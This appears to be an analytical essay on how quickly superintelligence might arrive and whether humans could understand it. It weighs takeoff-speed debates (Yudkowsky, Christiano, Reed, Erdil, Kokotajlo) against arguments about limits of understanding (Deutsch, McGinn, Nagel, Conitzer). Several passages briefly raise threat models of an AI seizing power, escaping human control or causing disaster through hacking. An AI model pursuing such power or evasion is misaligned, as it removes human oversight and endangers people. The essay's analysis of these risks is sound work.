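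Yudkowsky also rejects the test based on world output. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, because regulation and slow adoption keep the economy on its trend. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly get vaccines to people any sooner. If he is right about the economy, output might give no warning even if AI's abilities rose smoothly for ten years. Christiano replied that, to the extent Yudkowsky's views implied anything about 2015 to 2020, they seemed "much more wrong than right".

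Astral Codex Ten reported that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance even while he was the main defender of gradual progress. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If that happened and world output soon doubled in a single year, the forecast in *Takeoff Speeds* would have failed, because there would have been no time for output to double over four years first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. But Christiano was talking about how well people would manage the change, and AI's abilities could rise continuously even if people managed it badly.

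### Whether there is a single line to cross

The phrase "slightly worse AI" suggests a scale on which one system sits just below another. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, denied in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that any such scale exists. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so it means nothing to call a machine "smarter than humans". A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody ranks squirrels above us. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expects AI to have a mix of abilities unlike any human's, performing at superhuman levels in some areas and making mistakes in others that few people would make.

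Current systems fit this description. Patel (2026) notes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't do the work of his video editor. If machines overtake people on one task at a time, there is no obvious place for a break.

But uneven capability can also be used to argue for a jump. A car has to be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a driver. By the time it can handle the hardest part, it may be far better than any person at detecting bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when people switch to such cars. AI Impacts replies that people rarely hand over a whole job at once. They use a machine for the parts it does well, even if this is somewhat inefficient, so the gains arrive gradually. New kinds of systems also replace old ones all the time without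 causing many large jumps.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether superintelligence makes sense at all on Aaronson's blog in 2022. Pinker sees intelligence as a set of mechanisms for solving particular problems, and thinks that people who talk about superintelligence treat it as a substance of which a machine could have more and more. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition, but offered an example. Imagine an AI that has the thoughts Albert Einstein would have had, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein took about ten years to get from one to the other, and a thousandth of that is under four days.)

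The example shows that a mind can be far beyond ours even if nobody has agreed on a scale for comparing minds. It only has to do better at each of the many things people care about, and Bostrom's definition requires only that it do so in "virtually all domains". So Kelly is wrong that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, even if he is right that most pairs of minds can't be ranked. The example is less useful for showing how far speed alone would go. Einstein spent his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics without finding one, and the fast version might have failed in the same way in eleven days.

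There is also some evidence that different abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor, g, which typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in people's scores. Patel sees something similar in AI research. Engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images and general text too. They first developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on school mathematics and simple coding.

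If AI has a strong general factor, it will overtake people on many tasks within a short period, and the change will look fairly sudden. If it doesn't, it could take decades to overtake them on the same tasks. The human evidence can't settle whether AI has such a factor, because g, the general factor in human intelligence, describes differences between people with similarly built brains. GPT-6 gives some support to both sides. According to Patel, it is much better than GPT-3 at basically everything, but its advantage over humans is confined to a few kinds of work.

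### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) gives a reason for the unevenness and concludes that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed's premise is that neither people nor AIs get good at most things without practice. Much of the recent progress has come from training environments, which are artificial tasks with automatic scoring. At Mechanize, a company that builds them, an engineer may spend a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that a truly general mind would need so many separate fixes.

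AI companies also lack training data for most tasks. The internet contains a great deal of writing about running a company or winning a negotiation, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing these things. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Coding is the main exception, because programs are text and programmers have put billions of lines of code online.

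One reply is that future systems will learn from much less data. Reed answers that even a thousandfold improvement would not help with a task that has no relevant data. Another reply is that AI researchers could simulate the missing experience, but in a closed data centre they would have no way to check whether the simulation was right. On SWE-bench, a test in which AI repairs real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept. If grading is this unreliable in coding, Reed asks, how could an AI tell from a test score that its successor had become better at winning a presidential election?

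Reed suspects that some of the data can't be simulated even in principle, an idea he borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. For example, customers reveal whether they want a product only when somebody offers it to them. Reed illustrates the problem with the board game *Twilight Imperium*. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the other players wreck it almost at once. An AI that had improved itself in isolation might see its plans fail just as quickly when it first dealt with the world.

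A cleverer reply is that the AI could invent an excellent method of learning on the job and pick up whatever it doesn't know after release. Reed thinks researchers could not tell whether such a method was good without trying it on a wide range of real problems. He concludes that companies will have to put AI to work throughout the economy to get those problems, which takes time and which outsiders would notice. He doesn't think this rules out superintelligence, and he expects the world to look nothing like normal in fifty years.

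### Where machines can check their own work

The argument is weakest in subjects where a computer can check the answer. A proof-checking program can verify mathematics inside a data centre without feedback from customers or voters, and there are plenty of open problems to practise on. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. In such subjects an isolated AI can find problems and tell whether it is getting better at them.

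Research on AI may be a subject of this kind. Patel points out that developers already judge a new model partly by how well it predicts text kept out of its training, which a computer can score exactly. He suggests other measures that would apply to any design, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel also commissioned a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which the data accounted for more of the progress than the designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. They did this without being experts in the subjects it covered, so automated researchers might be able to do it too.

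This is a good answer to the claim that an isolated AI could not improve at all. It doesn't fully answer Reed, because an AI could become much better at predicting text about negotiations and still negotiate badly. The unfamiliar video game is a more relevant test because it measures learning directly, but games have clear rules and a score. Nobody knows how well skill at learning new games would carry over to learning politics or medicine.

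Christiano thinks the gap between training and the real world may matter less than Reed does. According to Patel's summary of the interview, he argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Such a system could be clumsy at first in business or politics and still learn faster than the people around it. It also wouldn't need to be good at everything, because overwhelming ability in one area, such as hacking, might be enough to cause a disaster. Reed's argument is therefore stronger evidence that superintelligence, which requires breadth, won't arrive quickly than that danger won't arrive suddenly.

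### Bottlenecks and Erdil's forecast

AI could also become extremely capable and still change society slowly. In the 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them, which happen at different speeds. They also called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

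Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasize bottlenecks but expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs would still need clinical trials, which take years. The researchers want institutions to look for ways to make trials faster, so they treat bottlenecks as things people can change. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see "a growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to verify and its results on open-ended ones. They note that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

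Yudkowsky believes something similar about the economy, but he draws the opposite lesson from it. Both sides think that regulation and habit can hold back the effects of powerful AI for a long time. Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as a source of stability while society adapts. Yudkowsky fears that the delay would hide the danger until an AI was strong enough to ignore those institutions. They disagree partly about whether any AI could become that strong. An AI trying to seize power would not wait for regulatory approval, as a company must before it sells a drug.

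Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects rapid progress but probably no explosion in the next few years. In a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil attributes their disagreement to how likely each thinks a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI keeps getting better at using a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed real-world data until it makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and expects AI to quickly become efficient with data once it has fully automated AI research.

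Even if AI made ten years of progress in six months, it would be only 9.5 years ahead of its earlier trend, and AI Impacts requires at least ten years for a jump. The progress would also probably come in many steps. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how strong and lasting the feedback will be, but there could be no jump whichever of them is right.

Erdil's median date for automating all work is 2040, which would still be an extraordinarily fast change by historical standards. Patel says the two men agreed on more than he expected, including that society needs a serious plan in either case. Erdil predicts that in 2027 robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed, and AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games.

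## The case that human understanding has no ceiling

Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks people can in principle understand anything that any other mind could. A superintelligence might think a million times as fast as we do and remember far more, but he believes we could still learn its ideas. His argument starts from a property of computers called universality.

### Why a laptop can do a supercomputer's work

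Suppose you use a pocket calculator to find out whether 221 is prime. You divide it by 2, see that the answer isn't whole, try 3, 5, 7 and 11, and get exactly 17 when you divide by 13. The calculator did every division, but you chose each one, looked at the result and decided whether to carry on. A simple calculator couldn't do your part, however much time it had, because it can't store a list of instructions or let one result determine what it does next.

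A laptop keeps its instructions in a memory that it can rewrite, and an instruction can send it to a different place in the list if, say, a remainder is zero. In 1936 Turing showed how little a machine needs to do this. His imaginary machine reads a symbol on a tape, writes another in its place, moves along the tape, and picks its next step according to what it has just read. With the right instructions and enough tape, it can imitate any other machine of this kind. Nobody has since built a computer that can work out something Turing's machine can't.

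A laptop can compute whatever a supercomputer can. It runs a program that imitates the supercomputer's circuits one small step at a time, and uses external drives when its own memory is full. If the supercomputer does a million trillion operations a second and the laptop does a trillion, a job that takes the supercomputer a day will take the laptop about 2,700 years, but the answer will be the same. A laptop can also compute every function that a quantum computer can, although for some of them the quantum computer needs far fewer steps than any method yet found for a laptop.

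Universal computers are also cheap. In a conversation with Pinker that Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch pointed out that his washing machine contains one, though Pinker replied that it would be a poor choice for playing video games. Manufacturers used to design circuits that could only run washing machines, until it became cheaper to program a general-purpose chip.

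### Deutsch's argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that universality can arrive in a single leap. *Book Review*, a summary of the book, illustrates this with number systems. The ancient Greek system could not represent numbers beyond a certain size. Tally marks have no such limit, but writing a million takes a million strokes. Hindu-Arabic numerals can represent any whole number compactly, so a later system might be more convenient but could not represent more whole numbers.

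Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar leap when our ancestors began to create explanations. They guessed why something happened, criticised the guess and replaced it with a better one. He calls a mind that can do this a universal explainer, meaning that it can create and understand any explanation that can be understood. If explaining is a general procedure, there is no higher level for a superintelligence to reach. Deutsch concludes that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal".

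Deutsch gives the argument in two parts in an interview that Patel published as *David Deutsch*. The part about hardware is that brains are universal computers, so only speed and memory limit the programs they can run. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. A superintelligence also couldn't owe its ideas to a special component that brains lack, because any such component would only process signals, and an artificial device could do the same job by sending the same signals to the rest of a person's brain.

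The software question is whether there are concepts people could never grasp, even with better hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects there are. He points out that apes can't understand quantum mechanics, and says there may be something beyond it that extraterrestrials understand and we can't. Deutsch replies in the book that this amounts to an appeal to the supernatural, and that if we are willing to believe in a realm only superhumans can explain, we might as well have kept believing in the Greek gods.

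Deutsch's reply works only if "explicable" already means "explicable to humans", which is what he is trying to prove. Apes can't understand quantum mechanics, but it isn't supernatural, because humans can explain it. In the same way, a theory that only a superintelligence could follow wouldn't be supernatural, because the superintelligence could explain it.

The hardware part of the argument is much stronger, but adequate hardware isn't enough for understanding. A washing machine contains a universal computer and understands nothing. Deutsch told Patel that somebody could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. On his account, then, apes have adequate hardware for quantum mechanics but lack the software. People might be in the same position with a superintelligence's theories. If a person's neurons had to be rewritten before they could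 follow a theory, time and teaching would not have been enough, so there would still be a break in kind.

Deutsch also argues from the laws of physics that people with the right knowledge can achieve any physical change that no law of nature forbids. If every law permitted some change but no knowledge could make it achievable, that impossibility would itself be a regularity in nature, and therefore a law or a consequence of one. This argument supports the power of knowledge, but it doesn't establish that the human mind can acquire all the knowledge needed.

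The physicist Jochen Szangolies has used universality to argue against the comparison that a superintelligence is to us as we are to a dog. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any list of instructions, including the superintelligence's own, which a dog can't do however long it has. Vinge's very fast dog would never have a human insight, but a very fast human could at least retrace every step of a greater mind's thinking. This shows that the gap between us and a superintelligence is different from the gap between a dog and us, but it doesn't show that the human would understand those steps.

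### A break below human level and none above it

Deutsch's view implies a sharp break on the way to human-level AI. He uses AGI to mean a program that can create explanations, and he thinks ordinary AI is heading in the opposite direction. The summary of *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, says, "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's 1948 design has come from focusing the program more narrowly on moves that are likely to win. An AGI could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or could invent a different game.

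Patel objected that newer programs such as AlphaZero work out good play for themselves. Deutsch agreed that this was possible in chess but said it was not possible in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas. When somebody first thought people would want a smartphone, most others expected it to fail. Deutsch said an AGI, but no mere AI, could have had that idea.

Deutsch expects a break in kind, which need not show up as a jump on any graph. He thinks our ancestors could create explanations before modern humans evolved, but then made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. Early societies used the new ability to copy their elders' skills faithfully and suppressed anyone who tried to change them. If he is right, the most important threshold in the history of intelligence had little visible effect for thousands of generations.

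Deutsch expects minds above the threshold to differ only in speed and memory, and he thinks technology can equalise both. People have used tools to extend their thinking since they invented writing and tallying. He also considers a runaway explosion one of the least plausible parts of the case for AI doom, because an AGI would have to do experiments to develop better hardware, and experiments take time however fast it thinks. That is a reasonable answer to an explosion that depends on new hardware, but it doesn't address the software-only version that Erdil and Kokotajlo debated.

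### Finite brains and finite computers

Unlike Turing's machine, which has an unlimited tape, a brain has limited memory. Patel disputed that people could easily expand the memory and speed of their brains. He also suggested that we may only ever be able to reach a finite amount of matter, which would limit all computation.

Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about once a decade, so it makes little sense to rely on them to predict the universe's fate. He guesses that there is no such limit. If there is one, it will come from the universe rather than from human brains, and people will still be free to choose what to think about within it. This reply works well for superintelligence because a cosmic limit would apply to superintelligent minds as well as human ones.

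A shortage of memory could still matter well before that. Suppose a theory makes sense only to somebody who can keep ten thousand interacting parts in mind at once. Somebody with less memory could write all the parts down but, looking at only a few at a time, might never see how they fit together. The difference in memory would then have much the same effect as a difference in kind.

People often get round the limit on how much they can hold in mind by grouping things. A mathematician who has proved a long lemma can then use it as a single step, without rethinking its proof. Much of science works this way, which supports Deutsch's view. But some truths may not break into pieces small enough for us. To understand those, we would need extra memory that worked as part of our own thinking, and a notebook or a separate computer might not be enough.

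Deutsch wants anyone who proposes a limit on human understanding to explain exactly why it exists. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable propositions, which nobody can prove or refute from a given set of axioms. He doesn't think even those would stop us from understanding the world. If the laws of physics included a function that nobody could compute, physicists could call it *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They would know why they couldn't make some predictions.

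People can understand something without being able to calculate it. Weather forecasters, for example, understand a good deal about storms that they can't predict a month ahead. When Patel asked what could falsify the claim that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said it was a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong. His case therefore depends on whether every proposed limit on understanding is a bad explanation. One such limit is what the philosopher Colin McGinn calls cognitive closure, where a mind's makeup prevents it from grasping some property or theory.

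### Differences between people

If everyone is a universal explainer, everyone should be able to understand quantum computing. Patel cited a survey in which 21–24% of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether those adults could learn quantum computing.

Deutsch said yes, apart from people with serious brain damage. He thought a problem affecting 24% of the population was "definitely" one of software, which includes a person's ideas, interests and culture. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He thinks people who can't read a licence are in a similar position, except that they would have to learn much of a culture as well as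 a language.

Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about what you would get by testing the same person on different days. Deutsch answered that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If adults unconsciously respond to some feature that identical twins share, the twins will get similar treatment even in separate homes. Patel pointed out that researchers would somehow have to keep missing a feature that parents respond to so reliably.

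Patel's argument in that exchange is stronger, but it does little to weaken the case for universality. Genes could have a large effect on how fast people learn without making any theory permanently impossible for someone to understand. Pinker, who takes the genetic evidence more seriously than Deutsch does, told him that heritability concerns differences within a group. It can't explain how a particular person came up with a new idea.

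A bigger problem for Deutsch is that his explanation is hard to test. If somebody studied quantum computing for twenty years and still didn't understand it, he could say they hadn't wanted to understand it enough, or that their existing ideas hadn't prepared them for it. Either might be true, but it is difficult to think of any failure to learn, except one caused by brain damage, that he would have to count as evidence of a limit.

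### 63,000 years of arithmetic

Today's language models are programs, so a person could in principle do their calculations by hand. To produce one word-piece, the short unit of text in which these models write, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its active parameters, the stored numbers that it uses for that piece. With a trillion active parameters, that makes 2 trillion operations. At one operation a second, without sleeping, a person would need

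2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 31,557,600 seconds in a year ≈ 63,000 years.

A person doing a language model's calculations by hand would need about 800 lifetimes of 80 years to produce one word-piece, which could be a word as short as "the". An answer of 500 word-pieces would take some 32 million years. Copying out the parameters, at 500 to a page, would fill two billion pages. If the person made one mistake in every million operations, they would make two million mistakes on the first word-piece, so they would have to check their work as they went. Eight billion people sharing the work perfectly could finish a word-piece in just over four minutes.

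When they finished, they would know which word-piece the model produces and could confirm that every step followed the rules, but they would have no idea why those steps lead to a sensible sentence. The philosopher John Searle described a similar case in 1980. Somebody who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese, and gives good answers without understanding them.

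Doing the work faster would not improve anyone's understanding. A laptop with enough memory that did a trillion operations a second would produce the word-piece in two seconds, but its owner would understand as little as the person who had spent 63,000 years on it. Technology can equalise speed and memory, as Deutsch says, but this can still leave people without the explanation.

Deutsch distinguishes understanding from following steps. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he repeats an old joke that a computer is a TOM, a "Totally Obedient Moron", with no idea what it is doing or why. The person with the pencil would be acting as one. In Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, an interview from September 2025, he rejects the idea that a teacher can pour knowledge into somebody, because the learner has to guess what the teacher means.

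A curious person doing the arithmetic might notice, after enough word-pieces, that a certain group of numbers rises whenever the text is about chess. They might then guess what the group is for and test the guess on the next sentence. They would be doing science on the model, and might eventually explain much of what it does. Universality guarantees that they can carry out every step of the computation, but not that they will find this explanation.

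Saying that people could understand anything "in principle" still rules out the idea that a superintelligent program would perform a kind of computation they could never follow step by step. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* conceded much the same when it allowed humans infinite time. But this doesn't help someone who has to decide this year whether to follow a machine's advice, because an explanation that takes 800 lifetimes to work through might as well be beyond human understanding.

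### Altman's quantum-gravity test

On September 24, 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was at the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters to collect an award. According to Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, his host asked about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in its author, David Deutsch, on a live link from Oxford. Deutsch has long argued that brute-force training alone can't produce a true mind.

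Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model could also tell "its story of how it did it", as quoted in a Windows Central article, including the problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one. Altman asked whether this would convince him, and Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

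In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and that we recognise people as general intelligences by their stories. So if a model solved quantum gravity, its reasons for choosing the problem would matter to him as much as the solution. Windows Central objected that a model could do this without being good at a wide range of other things, but Deutsch isn't looking for breadth.

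Deutsch's answer fits awkwardly with his claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. GPT-8 would presumably be developed from today's models. If it passed, either its development had included some new ingredient or ordinary progress in AI had led to AGI.

The test also requires a story that Deutsch or another human judge could follow. He has no reason to worry about this, since he thinks people can understand any explanation. But if he is wrong, a machine could find a correct theory of quantum gravity, give its honest reasons, and fail because nobody understood them.

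## The case that some things lie beyond human minds

Deutsch wants anyone who believes in a limit on human understanding to explain where it comes from. The usual answer is that the brain is an organ, and every organ is good at some jobs and useless for others. In his 1975 book *Reflections on Language*, the linguist Noam Chomsky divided unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they will never solve. He has often used the example of a rat in a maze. The rat can learn many complicated routes, but it will never learn to turn right at every prime-numbered fork, because it can't form the idea of a prime number.

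Chomsky considers it a truism that humans have limits of this kind, as Boudry, Vlerick and Edis report in *The end of science?* (2020). In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that any finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". His argument doesn't depend on evolution. If Fodor is right, there will also be things a superintelligence can't understand, and humans could understand some of them.

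But a fixed structure can allow an enormous range of results. Writers can spell an unlimited number of books with 26 letters, and a laptop's unchanging circuits can run any program that fits in its memory. Biology makes it likely that human thought has some limit. Until we know more about the brain, though, we can't rule out that this limit lies beyond anything science will ever need.

The philosopher Colin McGinn named and defined this idea in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property, and closed to a theory if they cannot extend to an understanding of it. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though its body contains electrons. McGinn calls closure relative if another kind of mind could solve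 the problem, and absolute if no possible mind could. Armadillos, for example, are only relatively closed to arithmetic, because humans can do it. A superintelligence could understand something that is closed to us only if our closure to it is relative.

### Missing concepts, insights and experiences

People who say that something is beyond us may mean that we lack a concept, an insight or an experience.

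The most severe limit is being unable to form a concept. Someone who can't form a concept can't state a truth that involves it, or even ask the question that truth would answer. Rats are in this position with prime numbers. People face a lesser limit with ideas they could understand but would never have thought of themselves. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper about language models as alien minds, discusses an "alien space of science" made up of coherent lines of research that existing scientists are unlikely to propose. Once a machine has put such an idea into words, people can evaluate it and add it to human science.

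People who lack insight into a truth can still state, test and use it, but they can't see why it holds or picture what it describes. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. You can make a cube by joining each corner of one square to the matching corner of another, and a tesseract by doing the same with two cubes. Each cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, so the tesseract has 16 corners and 32 edges (12 from each cube, plus the 8 joins). Anyone can follow this count, but probably nobody can picture the result. Quantum mechanics may be a more serious case. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet the physicist Richard Feynman thought he could safely say that nobody understood it.

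A person can lack an experience and still understand the relevant theory. Someone blind from birth can learn all of optics, and might know more about red light than any painter, without knowing what red looks like.

### Nagel's bats

*What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gives the best-known example of an experience humans lack. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening to the echoes, from which they judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things around them. If you imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, you learn only what it would be like for you to behave like a bat. Nagel wants to know what it is like for the bat, and he thinks nobody can work that out by adding to human experience or taking parts of it away. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes,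 so bats may be a little less alien than he supposed, but those people still hear the echoes as humans do.

Nagel adds that intelligent bats or Martians who studied humans might find our experience just as impossible to conceive. They would be wrong to conclude that it had no precise character, and we know this because we have the experience. We would make the same mistake if we denied that bats had an inner life merely because we couldn't describe it.

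Nagel concludes that there are facts beyond the reach of human concepts. We might miss some facts by accident. For example, infinite numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them. But Nagel thinks there could also be facts that humans could never represent, however long we survived, because our minds can't work with the right kind of concept. In his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, he argued more generally that things may have properties we can never grasp.

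The bat example gives little support to that wider claim. Nagel himself says that a Martian scientist without sight could understand lightning and rainbows as physical phenomena. If every fact closed to us were like the bat's experience, a superintelligence might have an inner life that we couldn't share, but we could still learn its physics. A break in kind already exists between humans and bats, since neither can share the other's experience, but it doesn't make either species a superintelligence.

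### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn tries to show that humans cannot grasp the scientific theory that explains how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, is responsible, because otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. People could look for P by examining their own experience or by studying the brain from outside, but he argues that neither method can find it.

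Introspection reveals a pain but not how the pain depends on neurons. McGinn adds an argument based on Nagel's bats. A general theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience. McGinn thinks nobody could understand that explanation without knowing what the experience is like. Since humans can't know that, he concludes that we can't understand a theory covering every kind of conscious creature.

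Studying the brain from outside reveals things laid out in space, with shapes, colours and textures. McGinn predicts that his readers won't be able to imagine seeing anything in a brain that would make it clear why the brain is conscious. Scientists can infer properties they can't see, but he thinks these inferences never take them far enough. For instance, people arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. He argues that scientists need only more physical properties to explain physical observations, so they would never have a reason to introduce P, the property that explains consciousness.

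That last step is doubtful. A quantum state isn't a small version of anything people have seen. Physicists describe it with mathematics, and McGinn admits that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. He suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts without relying on either might explain consciousness. But humans already form some concepts this way, and he doesn't show that those could never be enough. Brain researchers also have more to explain than physical observations, since they can ask people what they are experiencing.

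Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn mistakes a missing insight for a missing concept. McGinn describes how our heads spin when we think about mind and matter, but quantum mechanics has the same effect, and physicists still found an accurate theory. Vlerick and Boudry add that a theory can feel perfectly clear and still be false, like the ancient astronomy that put the Earth at the centre.

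Their criticism fits McGinn's 1993 book, which they quote most, better than it fits his 1989 paper. In the paper, McGinn imagines God giving us P and thinks we would then stop being mystified. He believes the difficulty lies in forming the concept, so our bewilderment is only a symptom.

Even if McGinn is right, being cleverer than humans might not help a superintelligence. He says our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and would still be stumped if they formed their ideas about the world by perception and introspection. In *too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, Fodor summarises the position as the view that we are either not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way". Only the second description fits McGinn's own example. A machine would have to form concepts differently, and McGinn leaves open whether any possible mind could do that.

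### Questions nobody can ask

People who wonder about consciousness know what they are wondering about. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist Wolpert (2022) is interested in questions that people can't even conceive of. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, can't conceive of a question about physics, let alone answer one. Wolpert isn't concerned with mathematical statements that nobody can prove, because people can still write those down.

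Wolpert emphasises how limited human language is, and asks whether mathematics shares its limits. Every theorem and written theory is a finite string of symbols. It may be a lucky coincidence that reality can be described so well in this form. Or people may notice only the parts of reality that fit, and not know that anything is missing.

The second possibility is hard to rule out, since nobody could produce an example of what was missing. But it wouldn't necessarily give a superintelligence an advantage. A digital computer program would also store its thoughts as finite strings of symbols, so if reality contains something that no such string can capture, the program would miss it too. A superintelligence would have an advantage only if the limit came from something more specific to humans, such as the kinds of pattern our brains can recognise.

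In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers what would happen if people had to instruct a mind with options that no human could think of. He can't give direct examples of such options, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs in those humans' voices.

In the opening memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease strikes, the humans have no idea what to do, because they have never studied anything the ants didn't ask for. In another memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the nests. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm.

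Tighter rules keep the humans from helping much. If they may only give advice, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infection. If they may act only in ways ants would recognise, they can steer a sick ant away from the nest but can't make an antifungal drug. Finally, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that understood the offer would no longer be much like ants.

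The memoirs illustrate a very wide gap but don't show that superintelligence would create one. Conitzer considers whether machines will have "not much further to go" beyond us, perhaps because language and culture let human understanding keep growing. He doubts it, pointing out that after a century physicists still have little intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics. Unlike the ants, though, physicists have the relevant concepts, so they can still decide whether to build a laser.

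Humans also recognize that there may be things they can't understand, which ants presumably don't. A superintelligence could tell people that it had a treatment it couldn't explain, describe the effects they would notice, and ask whether they wanted it. Patients often make decisions like this when they trust a doctor. This doesn't solve Conitzer's problem, because the most important effects might be ones people have no words for, but it gives them a choice that his ants never have.

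Bostrom extends the idea of missing concepts and experiences to values. In his essay *Transhumanist Values*, he suggests that the thoughts, feelings and activities available to humans are a tiny part of what is possible. Some of the rest might be extremely good, perhaps including music that sounds like noise to us. To explain how something could be valuable for us without our knowing it, Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value. Roughly, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. Nobody can yet be acquainted with these other ways of being, so we may have values we haven't discovered.

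We can't tell from the size of this unexplored territory how much of it is good, and a great deal could be dull or horrible. The test also has a problem, because if technology had to alter you a great deal before you could become acquainted with a new way of life, you might want it afterwards only because your tastes had been changed. Still, the general idea is plausible, since people do discover unexpected value in ordinary life, for instance when they have children. Bostrom doesn't think these ways of being will stay closed forever, and he wants people to use technology to reach them.

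### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the comparison with animals. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he pointed out that a monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't understand the question. People, he argued, do understand questions about consciousness and free will, or they wouldn't find them so puzzling. He asked Chomsky and Fodor for a clear case of a creature that is baffled by a question and would stay baffled even if it were given the true answer. In a 2017 book that Boudry and colleagues quote, he added that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has raised "a topic of investigation", and so has begun a process that may show the question can be answered.

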